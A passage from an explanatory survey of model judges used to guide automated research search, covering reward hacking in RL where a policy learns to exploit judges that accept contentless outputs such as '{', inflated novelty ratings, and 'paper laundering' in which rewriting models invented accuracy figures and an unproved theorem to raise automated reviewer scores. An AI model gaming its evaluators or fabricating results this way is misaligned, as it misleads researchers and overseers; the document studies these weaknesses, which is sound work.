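Zhang and colleagues scored the answers with another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which checked each one against a list of criteria for that question. One of the two judges was a smaller model from the same family. If the judges and this grader overrated the same kinds of answer, selection would favor those answers and scores would rise even if the answers were no better. The self-play experiments show that even judges from different families can share such weaknesses. This seems unlikely to explain the whole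 gain, since the Qwen judge also chose higher-scoring answers, but nobody can tell from these scores how much of the gain is real.

The criteria probably made the judges' task easier too. A typical criterion is whether an answer states that iron supplements can upset the stomach. This is much more specific than whether an idea is novel, and whoever wrote the criterion already knew what a good answer should contain. The gains are therefore encouraging for tasks where someone can write such a list in advance, but they are weaker evidence about judges that have to decide what makes a new idea good.

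Results were less consistent with beam search, in which the judge rates unfinished answers, the model continues the highest-rated ones, and the process repeats. This is closer to an evolutionary search because each choice affects what the model writes next. On scientific questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 with a single ordinary answer and between 40.5 and 54.8 with beam search, depending on the judge and the amount of computation. On medical questions, the same model improved from 52.2 to as much as 66.0 with beam search. More computation raised the score in every case.

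Zhang and colleagues also used judges' scores to train small models. Ratings from 0 to 10 led to better models than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 with the stronger judge. Yet the stronger judge was less accurate when it gave ratings in all four settings where the researchers checked. Ratings probably helped training because they distinguished between answers that had received the same verdict. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will direct a search.

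Training on a model's own judgments can also work. Zhou cites *RLSR* (Simonds et al., 2025), in which a model improved through reinforcement learning on rewards it assigned itself, without reference answers. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on how many errors the judge accepts and how easily the model produces those errors.

### Which loopholes a model finds

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this idea directly. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as its only reward. Unlike Zhou's judges, the judges here were given the correct answer, but some still accepted contentless responses such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers studied 14 such patterns to find out which one the model would learn to exploit first.

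They predicted that it would be the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the expected number of responses per training step that follow the pattern and that the judge accepts. Each step had 256 responses. If the model writes "{" in 4% of them and the judge accepts it 63% of the time, its exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.63, or about 6.5. If the judge accepts it only 13% of the time, its exposure falls to 1.3.

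By itself, the model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and in control runs it didn't exploit even the most vulnerable judge within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to its earlier training in varying amounts. In the main experiment, the model exploited a judge in 12 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs. The model didn't exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in the main experiment.

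These results help explain why optimization does not exploit some judges. xVerify, a small judge built for checking answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no run exploited it. A judge's general accuracy was less informative than how often it accepted the patterns. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers than the model it was developed from (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" far more often. With hard problems, training exploited it in all three runs, compared with one of three for the original model. Qwen3.6-35B, a much larger and newer judge, rejected nearly every pattern but accepted "{" on 85% of problems.

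All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on problems that the model rarely solved. The training method compares each response with seven others to the same problem, so a response earns more credit when the judge rejects most of the others. An accepted exploit therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. Searches for new results are likely to have a similar weakness, because most honest attempts at a hard problem score badly.

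Zhou ranks settings by vulnerability with a similar measure, which multiplies the share of answers that are wrong by the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. Both measures estimate how common accepted errors are before optimization begins. In the first self-play experiment, accepted errors made up about half of all answers. Yang and Shi's search probably also started with many, since several untuned harnesses already produced mostly false hypotheses. The specific criteria in the best-of-n experiments may have left fewer errors for the judges to accept.

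In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, the judge rewarded a pattern between 234 and 804 times before the model clearly began to exploit it. An archive can preserve an exploit after a single success, so the threshold of 1.92 can't be used to judge what is safe in an evolutionary search.

Estimating exposure in advance also requires knowing which accepted outputs are wrong. Both studies had answer keys, but a team searching for research ideas would have to check a sample of the accepted ideas by other means. One check at the start may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had taken over in an earlier run, training exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than in the earlier run. In six runs with only two patterns, the one with the higher exposure always took over first. But in four of these runs, the judge accepted the other pattern more readily. In three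 of those four, that other pattern had taken over by the end, although its initial exposure was below 1.5.

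## Novelty as judged by a model

Yang and Shi's judge-led search banned hypotheses that experts would find obvious, which were the ones most often true. A judge that gives unlikely claims high novelty ratings may be right, because an unlikely claim is novel in one ordinary sense. But "novel" has at least four meanings, and an idea can be novel in one sense without being novel in the others.

### Four meanings of "novel"

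An idea may be called novel because nobody has published it. That judgment depends on which papers the idea is compared with, so *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) treats novelty as a relation between a paper and a body of earlier work. An idea may also be called novel because experts would have bet against it or had never thought of it, because a model gives it a low probability, or merely because its wording is unusual.

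Suppose nobody has published the hypothesis that a painkiller works better when patients swallow it with water from a blue cup, and that doctors would be surprised if it were true. A model trained on text about how a pill's color affects patients might rate the hypothesis as fairly plausible, but it is probably false. Calling it "chromatic vessel modulation of analgesic response" makes only the wording more unusual. The opposite hypothesis, that the cup's color makes no difference, is also unpublished and probably true, but too trivial to interest anyone.

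### Has somebody already published it?

Absence from the literature is the easiest of these meanings to test. Liu and Zhai had ten systems assess the novelty of published papers against earlier work on the same topic. They then added a copy of each paper to the earlier work, which should lower its novelty score. In other tests they added a paraphrase, or spread a quarter of the paper's claims across several other papers. The table gives, for four of the systems, the share of papers whose score fell.

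| System | Copy added | Paraphrase added | A quarter of the claims added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the most similar earlier paper | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| Word-matching check from AutoResearchClaw | 100% | 60% | 2% |
| Judge from the AI Scientist | 70% | 73% | 50% |
| RAG-Novelty | 28% | 26% | 24% |

The first two methods use no model judge. The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers, uses a language model to judge novelty after a literature search. RAG-Novelty uses a model to rate a paper's novelty from 1 to 10, given the paper and related work. The rating did not change for more than half of the papers.

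RAG-Novelty had looked like the best of these systems in an earlier test. Reviewers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rated the novelty of submissions in 2022 and 2023. On a sample of 200 papers with very high or very low ratings, RAG-Novelty's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' ratings. When Liu and Zhai replaced the related work in its prompt with related work for another paper chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared. RAG-Novelty was apparently judging how good the title and abstract sounded. The reviewers' ratings were also hard to separate from quality, since the novelty rating matched the decision to accept or reject for 93.5% of these papers. Agreement with human novelty scores is therefore weaker evidence that a model can judge novelty than it seems.

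A model can do much better when it must cite the earlier work. OpenNovelty, which writes an assessment with cited evidence, caught every copy, at least 96% of paraphrases and about three quarters of the cases in which the claims were spread across other papers. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. However, the tests used collections of only one or two thousand papers, far fewer than the real literature contains.

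### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist uses a model's preferences to run something close to an evolutionary search. A researcher describes a goal, and copies of the Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticize them, rank them and rewrite the better ones. A model ranks the hypotheses in a tournament by comparing two at a time, sometimes after a simulated debate.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two hypotheses have ratings A and B, the first has an expected chance of winning of

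1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A hypothesis rated 1,200 should beat one rated 1,400 about 24% of the time. If it wins, a common version of the Elo system multiplies the difference between the actual and expected scores (1 − 0.24 = 0.76) by 32 and moves about 24 points from the loser to the winner. A hypothesis gains much less by beating one rated well below it.

Comparing two hypotheses is probably easier than giving each a number from 1 to 10, and playing many matches averages out random errors but doesn't remove bias. If the judge consistently prefers the bolder of two claims, more matches will only rank claims by boldness more precisely. An Elo rating also depends on the competition, so a high rating may just mean that the other hypotheses were weak. Google reported that hypotheses kept improving as Co-Scientist used more computation, but where it measured improvement by Elo rating, this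 mainly shows that the judge preferred the later ones.

Liu and Zhai tested a different tournament, which researchers had used to rank machine-written research ideas by their chance of acceptance. When Liu and Zhai entered a copy of a paper, the original fell in the ranking, as it should if the ranking reflected novelty. But it fell by a similar amount when they entered an unrelated paper instead. Co-Scientist also has components that search and review the literature, so it may not share this weakness.

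Laboratory experiments provide better evidence for Co-Scientist than its ratings do. It proposed drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and some showed promise in cell lines. Nature Asia notes that these candidates would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly concludes only that the system, with expert guidance, generated candidates that gained support under particular laboratory conditions. Such successes can't show how much the tournament contributed without tests of the hypotheses it ranked low.

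Most of these hypotheses weren't very surprising. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls them largely straightforward claims that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a feature in *Nature*, describes a more surprising idea from a later test at the Whitehead Institute, a biomedical research center in Massachusetts. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student, asked Co-Scientist how to attack MYC, a protein that is overactive in most cancers. Overnight, the system read more than 700 papers, generated 108 strategies and rejected 107 of them.

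The remaining strategy was to glue together the clusters of proteins that activate the MYC gene until the DNA becomes unreadable. A company co-founded by the head of Pertl's laboratory was trying to do the opposite and dissolve such clusters. Her colleague Kalon Overholt said they had never thought of anything like the gluing strategy.

That means the experts did not expect the idea, but only an experiment can show whether it works. The experts also helped produce it, because Pertl and Overholt first spent almost an hour correcting the system, which had treated the clusters as the drug instead of the target. Some weeks later, Pertl repeated the request with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate, and Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis. Selection was strong, with one idea surviving out of 108, and the repeat suggests that the result depended a good deal on what the researchers asked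 for.

### Searching for variety

A tournament pushes every hypothesis towards whatever the judge ranks highest. Quality-diversity search is meant to avoid this by dividing the archive into cells and keeping the best candidate in each. If each cell holds stories with one combination of genre and ending, for example, a tragic romance competes only with other tragic romances.

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write candidate texts, assign them to cells of a grid and score their quality. Their search filled more cells with high-scoring creative texts than methods without the grid did, and human readers agreed reasonably well with the model's assessments. This agreement supports the model's judgments of stories and poems, whose quality is largely a matter of readers' opinion, but readers can't tell in the same way whether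 a hypothesis is true.

*OMNI*, by Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman and colleagues (2023), uses a language model's judgment of what is interesting to help choose tasks for an agent that learns by trial and error. The system measures whether the agent is making progress on a task, and the model filters out tasks that are learnable but dull, such as small variations on old ones. Agents trained this way did better than those that received random tasks or tasks chosen by progress alone. The model helped choose the tasks but didn't determine whether the agent had succeeded, so a poor choice wasted training time without producing a false result.

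Cells limit how far one exploit can spread, but the judge still picks the winner in each cell. If longer explanations always raise its score, every cell may end up with a long explanation. When a model assigns candidates to cells, its errors can also make the population look more varied than it is.

Designers can encourage variety without asking a judge to rate it. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared ideas that models wrote with and without papers to read. Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas written without any. But when ideas based on different sets of papers were pooled, four of five ways of choosing the papers raised diversity by 10.2% to 18.1%. Average novelty ratings barely changed, so a search that used only each idea's rating would have missed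 most of the difference.

### Comparing ideas with later papers

In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) asked whether a judge's ratings predict what researchers later publish. A Llama model generated 200 ideas in ten areas of AI research. For half of them, it could consult papers published before June 2023, and for the rest it received only a topic name. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated all the ideas. Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025.

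An idea matches a later paper if software finds their texts sufficiently similar. Each paper has an impact score of

0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue,

where citations run from 0 for the least cited paper to 1 for the most cited, and venue is 1 for a leading conference and 0 otherwise. The idea gets the score of its highest-impact match, or zero if it has none.

The judge's overall scores for the two groups were nearly equal, averaging 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. On the impact measure, ideas based on earlier papers averaged 0.297 and the others 0.119. Among the ideas based on papers, the judge's novelty rating had a correlation of −0.29 with impact, so ideas rated more novel tended to score lower on impact. For the other group the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be due to chance. One proposal for a game-theoretic approach to alignment among many agents scored 8 out of 10 but was too broad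 to match any paper.

The impact measure is itself a proxy, and it is biased toward familiar ideas. An idea that nobody else pursued for 30 months scores zero, however good it is. Even a perfect judge's novelty scores might therefore correlate negatively with this measure. Jiang acknowledges this bias and accepts it in order to measure whether ideas anticipate real research.

The scores also measure influence less well than the formula suggests. The median score for ideas based on papers was 0.403, and a leading conference alone adds 0.4. For many ideas, the score seems to reflect little more than whether they resembled a paper at such a conference.

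The models' training dates also make these results harder to interpret. The Llama model's training data extended to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. The judge is a 2025 model, and its training data may have included many more of them. If so, a low novelty rating for an idea that matched one of those papers would be correct as of 2025. Jiang's results are good evidence that the judge couldn't predict this kind of success, but they don't show that its novelty ratings were wrong. The judge's overall rating, which a search would be more likely to use, had a correlation of only −0.08 with impact among the ideas based on papers, too small to distinguish from zero.

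### Research questions that experts preferred

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) asked experts directly. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 computer-science papers. A model worked out what question each paper addressed, and other models then read the paper's main sources and proposed five questions of their own.

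For 50 cases, two experts judged whether the reconstructed question or the best of GPT-5.5's five questions was less obvious, without knowing which was which. Two model judges scored the same cases.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the question from the paper | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
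| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases and with the judges in 22% to 40%. But the comparison exaggerates the judges' preference for GPT-5.5's questions. The judges scored all six questions, and GPT-5.5 won if any of its five scored higher than the one from the paper. If a judge scored at random, without ties, GPT-5.5 would win five times out of six, or 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% could therefore arise without any preference for GPT-5.5's questions. The experts mostly preferred the question from the paper, and their result doesn't have this bias because they saw only two questions.

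That question had an advantage because it came from one of the most cited papers in its field, and the model that reconstructed it knew what the paper had achieved. An expert might also have recognized it. Few of the questions researchers ordinarily write down would do as well, so the result doesn't show that people in general ask better questions than GPT-5.5.

The experts complained that many of the model's questions were narrow and stayed too close to one source. When Sinhahajari and colleagues had Gemini rate this fault from 0 to 3, where lower is better, the papers' questions averaged 0.47. GPT-5.5's averaged 1.35, even though only the best of its five questions counted each time. So Gemini could detect the fault when the prompt described it, but hadn't done so when asked about novelty in general.

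Measuring the distance between texts wouldn't have helped. The papers' questions were slightly more similar to the background papers than GPT-5.5's were, so this measure would have rated GPT-5.5's questions as more novel, even though the experts saw them as small adjustments to existing work.

Model judges sometimes agree with people about novelty. Wang and colleagues had three doctoral students rate the novelty of 20 ideas, and a judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.68 when the ideas were compared with the papers the model had read. The correlation was 0.50 when the comparison also included papers from a web search. Both the judge and the students could see the relevant papers, which probably made agreement easier. With only 20 ideas, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

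### Ideas before and after execution

Experts can also overrate an idea when they have only a description of it. In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto involving more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, reviewers rated machine-written ideas as more novel than those of experts, though less feasible. This result was one of the most widely cited in favor of machine-generated research ideas.

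Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested what happened when people carried out such ideas, in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from an expert or a model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness fell significantly more for the models' ideas than for the experts' ideas. This erased the models' original lead, and the experts' ideas scored higher on several measures.

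An executed project shows reviewers much more than a proposal does, including whether the method worked, which comparisons it needed and how much of the original claim remained. The study was small and covered one field. A project's score also depends partly on who carried it out, but random assignment makes this unlikely to explain the whole difference. Liu and Zhai cite the study as evidence that novelty ratings for machine-written ideas are inflated, whether they come from people or models. Replacing the model judge with a human who also sees only the description would therefore not remove the problem.

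### A weak correlation is not yet an exploit

Jiang, Sinhahajari and colleagues, and Si's team all assessed ideas that nobody had optimized for a judge over many rounds. Their results show that an idea with little merit can get a high rating. A search could exploit this, but the results don't show that it would. Jiang warns that optimizing for a judge's score might push a system towards impressive but empty ideas. *HINDSIGHT* did not test this prediction.

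A low correlation between rating and merit may only make selection less effective, as random noise would. The search exploits the judge only when it finds something that keeps raising the rating without raising merit.

The same caution applies to encouraging results. Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's on ideas that models had written without a search. A search would soon produce different ideas, and the judge might not agree with people about those. Only an experiment that runs the search, as Yang and Shi's did, can show whether the agreement holds.

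### Surprise instead of a rating

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the judge's assessment of novelty with a measure of how much an experiment changes a model's estimate of how likely a hypothesis is. The system receives a dataset, proposes a hypothesis about it, and writes and runs code to test the hypothesis. The model makes its estimate before and after receiving the result, and the search favors lines of inquiry that produced large changes.

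The size of the change is called Bayesian surprise. In the simplest version, if the probability of a hypothesis moves from p to q, the surprise in bits is

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Moving the estimate from 20% to 90% gives about 1.65 bits, while moving it from 80% to 90% gives only 0.05. A hypothesis that sounds exciting scores zero unless the data change the estimate. This is a considerable advantage over a rating, because better wording alone can't produce an experimental result.

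Bayesian surprise measures how far a result departs from a model's expectations, which may differ from those of experts. Agarwal and colleagues found that about two thirds of the discoveries also surprised experts. But a discovery that surprises experts may still be false, and a fault in the analysis can produce a very surprising result. If the code mislabels a column, or a small dataset contains a chance pattern, the model's beliefs may shift for no good reason, and a search that rewards surprise will favor such errors.

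The more surprising a positive result is, the more likely it is to be false, for the same reason that a judge's precision is low when sound candidates are rare. Suppose that tests wrongly confirm 5% of false hypotheses and always confirm true ones. If a model correctly gives a hypothesis a probability of 50%, a positive result should raise it to 95%. If the probability starts at 2%, the same result should raise it to only 29%. A model that takes every result at face value will instead go from 2% to nearly 100% and give its highest scores to the findings that most need repeating. Correcting for the low starting probability reduces these scores, so the search is less likely to pursue false positives.

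The starting probability can also be wrong. Yang and Shi's first measure of surprise failed for this reason, even though they could look up which hypotheses were true. AutoDiscovery can't look this up, so it needs a sound experiment as well as a sound starting probability. Repeating the most surprising analyses on data not used in the search would catch many accidental patterns, but not a mislabeled column that appears in both datasets.

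## Paper quality and publishability as judged by a model

A finished paper gives a model judge more evidence than an idea does, because it contains results, comparisons and a description of the methods. It also gives the search more to change, including edits that might raise the score without another experiment, such as rewriting the abstract, softening a limitation or moving the best result to the first page.

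### One paper, several scores

Conference reviewers usually rate a paper on several scales. Soundness is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims. Presentation is how clearly the paper explains the work, and contribution is how much the result adds to what the field knows. Reviewers combine these into an overall rating, which leads to a decision to accept or reject.

Suppose a team carefully repeats a famous experiment and gets the same result. The paper is sound and clear, but its contribution is small, so a leading conference would probably reject it. Now suppose another team reports a startling result that it got only because some test data leaked into the training data. The paper is unsound, but its contribution looks large, and a reviewer who misses the leak may well recommend acceptance.

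A paper's chance of acceptance also depends on where the team sends it. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team submitted three of the AI Scientist's papers to an ICLR workshop that welcomed negative results. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. One of the three papers reported a negative result and got scores of 6, 7 and 6, which were high enough for acceptance, but the team withdrew it as planned. The team thought that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

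A search that uses the overall rating as its fitness can raise that rating by improving presentation or apparent contribution, even if soundness stays the same or falls.

### The AI Scientist's reviewer

Human reviewers can't rate thousands of machine-written papers, so the same team built a model judge called the Automated Reviewer. It receives a paper and the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. A model writes five separate reviews, then decides whether to accept or reject the paper by acting as an area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the others' opinions. The output also contains scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, the reviewer's confidence, and lists of strengths and weaknesses.

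Lu and colleagues compared these verdicts with ICLR's actual decisions. The model's training data might have included the papers from 2017 to 2024 and their outcomes, so the team also tested papers from 2025, after the training data ended. Their human baseline was a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions.

| | Second human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
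|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. A coin toss scores about 50%. The small drop after 2024 suggests that memorizing past decisions helped only a little. On this measure, the Automated Reviewer agreed with a conference's decisions about as well as a second committee did, and the developers conclude that it performs comparably to human reviewers.

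But the human committee and the Automated Reviewer make opposite mistakes. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of those that the conference had rejected. An author worried about an unfair rejection would do better with the Automated Reviewer, but false positives do more harm in a search for good papers. Suppose 1,000 machine-written papers include 100 that a conference would accept. At the 2025 rates, the Automated Reviewer accepts 83 of these and 468 of the others, so its precision is 15%. The human committee accepts 48 and 153, for a precision of 24%.

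Neither figure is good, and a designer could raise the Automated Reviewer's figure by requiring a higher score for acceptance. The comparison is also rough, because the figures for human reviewers come from a different conference and year, with a smaller share of accepted papers. Still, equal balanced accuracy doesn't make the two reviewers interchangeable in a search.

The developers used the Automated Reviewer to measure progress. Its scores for the AI Scientist's papers were higher when the underlying model was newer and when more computation was used per paper. The developers take this as evidence that quality is improving, which is plausible, since newer models write better code and make fewer mistakes. But newer models also write more convincingly, and the scores can't distinguish better research from more convincing writing. The only outside check on the AI Scientist's own papers was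 the workshop, where reviewers read three manuscripts that the team had hand-picked from a larger set.

### Accuracy on papers that nobody optimized

If 80% of the papers that deserve acceptance are polished, compared with 40% of the rest, a judge that uses only polish will accept 80% of the good papers and reject 60% of the others. Its balanced accuracy will be 70%, slightly higher than that of either the Automated Reviewer or the human committee. Once every author has a model polish the manuscript, the same judge will accept every paper, and its balanced accuracy will fall to 50%.

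Among papers written by people, polish and merit tend to go together, because careful researchers often write carefully too. Testing a model judge on such papers therefore can't show which of the two it relies on. A search can raise one without the other, and a judge that relies on polish will then fail, even if it did well in the test.

Machine-written papers also have faults that are less common in the papers used for the test. Lu and colleagues list wrong implementations of the main idea, duplicated figures and invented citations among the AI Scientist's common failures. A judge that reads only the manuscript may be unable to detect a wrong implementation, or to tell whether the system picked its best result using the test data.

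A much larger sample casts doubt on the claim of human-level reviewing, even for ordinary papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studied all 75,800 reviews of submissions to ICLR 2026, 21% of which detection software had labelled as entirely written by AI. For 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-written review, a random accepted paper had a higher average score than a random rejected one 82% of the time in the human reviews and 71% of the time in the AI-written ones.

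Part of this gap probably arises because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average over more reviews is less noisy. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap shrinks to five percentage points (80% against 75%). The area chairs also read these reviews before deciding, and may have trusted some more than others.

Baumann and colleagues compared individual scores on 60 of the papers. Human reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with each other and 0.15 with model reviewers' scores, so a model is not obviously worse than a second person at predicting one person's opinion. Scores from two models made by different companies had a higher correlation, 0.49. The models may have detected real quality that people miss, or they may share the same biases, as Zhou's judges did.

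The models also gave higher scores than human reviewers did. GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 out of 10 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 6.1, while the human reviewers averaged 4.3. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a similar pattern for research ideas, where models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale and no model's ratings correlated with experts' above 0.35. When most candidates get nearly the same score, which ones a search keeps depends on small and possibly meaningless differences.

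### Rewriting 60 papers for a higher score

Baumann and colleagues then tested how easily rewriting a paper could raise the score a model gives it. They had a model review each of the same 60 papers. A second model received the full text, the score and the review, with instructions to address every criticism and aim for a 10. It ran no new experiments. A reviewer model then scored the new version, which no person had checked. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

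They repeated this with all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Increases outnumbered decreases for every reviewer. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter, and the GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, perhaps because models give higher scores to text like their own. In one of the four prompts, they openly asked for wording that would bias an automated reviewer, but in the others they asked only for a better paper.

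The team calls this "paper laundering" and attributes the gain to style. The rewrites added 45% more words of emphasis, such as "robust", than they removed, and 78% more hedges, such as "may". They also made the papers more alike.

However, the experiment didn't hold the content fixed, because the model was prompted to add missing comparisons and deepen the analysis of the results. The researchers read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point and found that most of the edits were stylistic, but some changed the content. One paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures for different parameter settings. Another had a new theorem with no proof, and a third had generic answers to imaginary questions from reviewers. One reasonable addition was a discussion of the social effects of a method for making undetectable deepfakes.

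Five papers, all chosen for their large gains, can't show how common fabrication was in the other 55, or how much of the 0.45 came from style, honest clarification or made-up results. For a search, this mixture is worse than pure style would be. When a reviewer complained that an analysis was missing, the model invented one and the score went up. An evolutionary search guided by that score could then use the paper as a parent. *BadScientist* (2025) found more generally that papers written to look convincing, with no sound research behind them, could often be accepted by model reviewers.

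### Which kinds of rhetoric raise the score

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried harder to keep the science the same in a later study, *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers*. They chose 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote every paper in 12 ways, changing one of six aspects of its rhetoric in a positive or negative direction. For evidence framing, the positive version might stress that a method beat its rivals in four of five tests, while the negative version would report the same five results without comment. Some further rewrites combined all six aspects, bringing the total to 4,200 manuscripts including the originals. Five models reviewed them, at a total cost of about $29,000.

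| Aspect of the rhetoric | Change in score, positive version | Change in score, negative version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favorable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Confidence about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
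| Complexity of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The reviewers responded to how strongly a paper argued for its own results, while long words and elaborate sentences made almost no difference. Changing the emphasis on evidence from negative to positive raised the chance of a score of 6 or more, which counts as a weak acceptance, by 13 percentage points. The same change in confidence about novelty raised it by 12 points. Both figures are averages over both rewriters, all five reviewers and two reviewing prompts.

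The wording of evidence and novelty claims also moved the ratings for soundness and contribution more than the rating for presentation, which is the one it should mainly affect. Splitting the overall score into parts would therefore not have isolated the effect of the writing. A search that maximized only the soundness rating could still gain by stating the evidence more confidently. The penalties for cautious wording may matter as much as the rewards for confident wording, because a paper that states its limits carefully, as scientists should, tends to lose points.

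A stricter prompt told the reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. This lowered scores by 1.36 points on average, but the reviewers remained about as sensitive to rhetoric as before. Scoring every candidate more harshly does not make a judge harder to exploit in a search, where only the ranking of candidates matters.

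Li and colleagues also found that low scores tended to rise after a rewrite and high scores tended to fall, whether the rewrite was positive or negative. They treat the starting score as something that changes the effect of rhetoric. A simpler explanation is that the scores are noisy. A paper that got a 2 was probably somewhat unlucky, so a second review will tend to give it a higher score even if nothing has changed. This problem affects the differences in the table less, since the positive and negative versions come from the same originals.

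The science is less certain to have stayed the same. Software confirmed that citations, code and cross-references had survived, but the findings were protected mainly by the instructions to the models. The rewriters could edit tables and the discussion of results, and some may have changed what a paper claimed.

### How far rhetoric can take a search

The rhetoric study also has encouraging results for judged fitness. Scores rose by an average of 0.38 when Opus 4.8 made all six positive changes at once, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. Claude Sonnet 5 scored GPT-5.5's combined rewrites slightly lower than the originals. A second pass by Opus brought the total gain to about half a point, and further passes added less. Showing the rewriter a review of its first attempt didn't help.

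If rhetoric can raise a paper's score by at most about half a point, it is a limited bias, like a fixed bonus for including a formal proof. Such a bias would be tolerable early in a search, when candidates differ a lot, but it would decide more of the comparisons as candidates became similar.

Neither study ran a search. Li and colleagues rewrote each paper up to three times and kept every version, whatever its score. An evolutionary search would try many rewrites, keep the highest-scoring one and build on it, so averages over all rewrites probably understate how much a search could raise scores. Some of the extra gain would be luck, as it is whenever the highest score is selected, and some would come from rare edits that the particular judge happens to overrate. Fabricated results also have no obvious limit, since a model can keep inventing better ones.

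### Are human reviewers any better?

Human reviewers have many of the same weaknesses, and confident writing probably sways them too, though there is little direct evidence of this. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, which covers 8,485 ICLR submissions, found that papers with a visionary tone later got more citations and media attention, even after accounting for reviewers' ratings. This result concerns readers after publication, but the same tone probably impresses reviewers as well. Human review is also imprecise. In the NeurIPS experiment, another committee would have made a different decision on about half of the accepted papers.

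Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors are spread over many people with different expertise and partly cancel out. A trick that works on one reviewer may irritate the next, but it works on every paper if one model reviews them all. This argument is persuasive for a search, which can submit thousands of candidates to the same model and adapt to its scores. No author gets thousands of attempts with the same human reviewer. The argument is weaker as a general defense of human review, because reviewers trained in the same field also share fashions and prejudices.

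Another objection is that a rewrite may deserve its higher score. If the original put its main comparison in an appendix, moving it to the front helps every reader, and a reviewer who then gives a higher rating for soundness may have found evidence that the original already contained. This could explain part of the gain in both studies. It doesn't explain why a reviewer should rate a cautious version as less sound than a confident one with the same results, and it doesn't justify the invented accuracy figures.

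### Training a reviewer to look for unsound claims

General-purpose models may be the wrong judges. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do only the most objective part of reviewing, finding reasons why a paper's main claims might not hold. The model gives no overall score and does not assess novelty, interest or clarity.

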